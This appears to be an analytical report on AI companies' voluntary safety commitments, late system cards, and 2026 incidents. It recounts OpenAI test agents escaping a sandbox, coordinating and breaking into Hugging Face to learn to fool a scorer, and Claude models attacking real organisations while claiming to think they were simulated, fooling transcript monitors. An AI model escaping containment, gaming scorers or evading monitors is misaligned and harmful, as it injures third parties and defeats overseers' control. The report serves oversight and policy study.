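Stelling and colleagues counted 12 companies with a framework by late 2025. Sixteen had signed at first and others joined later, so at least four signatories had not published one. One of these was the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and still had not published a framework in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute also told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework. Apart from low grades, neither company seems to have faced any consequences.

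xAI met the deadline only on paper. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders. It then set itself a date of 10 May for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025) reported, before publishing a fuller framework in August.

In the August version, xAI made an unusually precise commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies, convincingly, that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. Even without that argument, an exception that a company announces only after a model has failed the test deserves little trust. The next model in dispute, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the threshold.

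The rule was clear enough for outsiders to see that the score exceeded its limit, but that clarity didn't make the apparent breach less likely. xAI had little reason to comply when it wanted to sell a coding model, and it faced no consequences when it didn't comply.

### Late and missing system cards

In 2023, AI developers promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model. The report is usually a system card, sometimes called a model card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The promise set no deadline, and several disputes followed.

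| Model | Release | What was missing | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | A model card, until mid-April | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | A system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | A system card, until August | No answer to reporters' questions |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated (Google) | 12 February 2026 | A published evaluation of the update | Earlier evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied |

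Google's case is the clearest. It called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most capable model yet (Fortune, 2025), and the campaign group PauseAI notes that anyone could use it for free. Calling such a release "experimental" makes no difference to the people using it. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling them, and that Gemini 2.5 had been rigorously checked, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the main complaint, which was that Google had not told the public about its checks when it released the model.

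OpenAI had a better defence, because the 2023 promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) also describes system cards as standard in the industry. Musk, who runs xAI, has called for stricter AI safety standards for years.

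The Deep Think dispute was about whether an old evaluation could cover a new product. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, then added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Even on Google's account, the score had more than doubled, so publishing the further evaluations at launch would have been the natural way to keep the promise.

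Most of these delays lasted days or weeks, and nobody has linked one to any harm. They still matter because a card published three weeks after launch can't help anyone who has to decide on the first day whether to use the model. A deadline in the original promise would have prevented most of the argument. Under California's law, lateness now has legal as well as reputational consequences for large developers.

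### The break-in at Hugging Face

Documents show little about whether controls work when a developer needs them. The most serious public failure so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had removed the safeguards its customers' models have, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep the models off the internet (OpenAI, 2026).

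The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, The Record reported.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
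- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** An internal service had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents got out again the next day.

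OpenAI lacked a rule that forced people to stop after a security alert. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July worked, and they came before the attack on Hugging Face. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the agents were cooperating, so they repaired one weakness and carried on. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though it has mostly described the failure as one of containment and monitoring. Both did fail, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened.

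Hugging Face, the victim, made the incident public on 16 July, when it announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI blocked the test, cut off most of the research environment's internet access, and stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack. The broader monitoring and the training pauses came later. OpenAI also repeated the test with the setup and instructions that ChatGPT customers get, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. This is the company's own result for a scenario it already understood, but it suggests that OpenAI was protecting its customers much better than everyone else from its internal tests.

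Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, unpaid. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had first said publicly that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but they could already produce answers. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI limited the inquiry mostly to 7–13 July, so it did not cover the warnings in May and June.

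It is hard to name a voluntary promise that OpenAI clearly broke, because its framework mainly covered launches and the company never meant to release the model behind most of the attack.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. Within a day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. It disclosed them a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while preparing material for METR, it found a fourth incident among transcripts that the first search had missed, which it published on 9 September.

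| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Confused a real company with a fictional target, copied its data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | Kept asserting that it was in a simulation, and continued |
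| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

The same control failed in all four cases, and Anthropic had been relying largely on that one layer of protection. An outside partner had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access. Neither company had checked this properly, nobody was watching the runs closely enough to step in, and the instructions didn't say which systems were off limits.

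None of the victims revealed these incidents. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so the public might never have heard of them if Anthropic had not searched. Anthropic deserves credit for searching, but it did not start until a rival had a similar incident, and the earliest intrusion dated from January.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have accepted the models' claim to have believed this. Claude Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran the scenario with clearer hints, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The second account is easier to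 believe because a company has little reason to invent a more embarrassing explanation.

Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which is troubling for anyone who relies on pre-deployment tests. In a later simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Nobody knows how well such simulations predict real conduct.

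Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what it may not touch, and watch the run live. These rules are sensible, but fairly basic for a company that had been running such tests since early 2025. The monitors that read transcripts afterwards still have a weakness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

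### Practices that spread and precautions that came early

Some evidence also favours the developers. No developer had a frontier safety framework before September 2023. About two years later 12 did, and most had adopted theirs before any law required one. All 16 companies in the White House study published something about their models' capabilities, and all but Apple described inappropriate uses. Companies have commercial reasons to advertise capabilities, but much less reason to list what customers shouldn't do.

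Anthropic has given outside reviewers more than the document it promises them in its written rules. The company had METR review its August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or censored their review but cut nothing. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October the company gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees.

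The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside opinion is especially useful on that question. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher adds that Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure unreasonably.

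Anthropic also took precautions that slowed its own work before anyone had shown harm. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat its training process. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. OpenAI's training pauses and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are comparable, but they came after the break-in.

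Anthropic described all this in August, when it had good reason to look careful, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the details. Some of it also served the company's commercial interest, since a model that cheats is a worse product and stolen weights would help rivals. But delaying new features while competitors were releasing theirs is hard to explain as publicity, and sceptics of self-regulation say companies won't show that kind of restraint. Anthropic also concedes that it overlooked outside tests in this work, and its models then escaped during those tests.

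### Measuring the harm prevented

None of these records measures how much harm the controls have prevented, because the scorecards mostly count documents and the incident reports describe cases where controls failed.

An experiment at Anthropic comes closest. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that its quality checks had flagged as open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations and tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly. This suggests that filtering out flawed tasks reduces dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic concentrated the flawed tasks more than ordinary training would, and the simulated attacks harmed nobody, so the result can't be used to calculate how much real harm filtering prevents.

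Publishing near misses would give researchers more events to count, provided companies also published how many runs they searched. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 runs. If nothing had changed, another 141,000 similar runs would produce about three more, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. Finding none would then be decent evidence that the new controls worked, but only if the search was thorough, and Anthropic's first search missed a case.

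Researchers would also need to know what each control changed. A developer could record every alert, what staff did about it, and whether it turned out to be false. For each launch, it could record its plans before the safety tests and then what it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of them. Outside testers could attack the same model with its safeguards on and off. If several developers kept such records in the same form, researchers could compare early and late adopters of a control, much as researchers did for chemical plants. OpenAI's record would have included the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the test continue, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face peaked.
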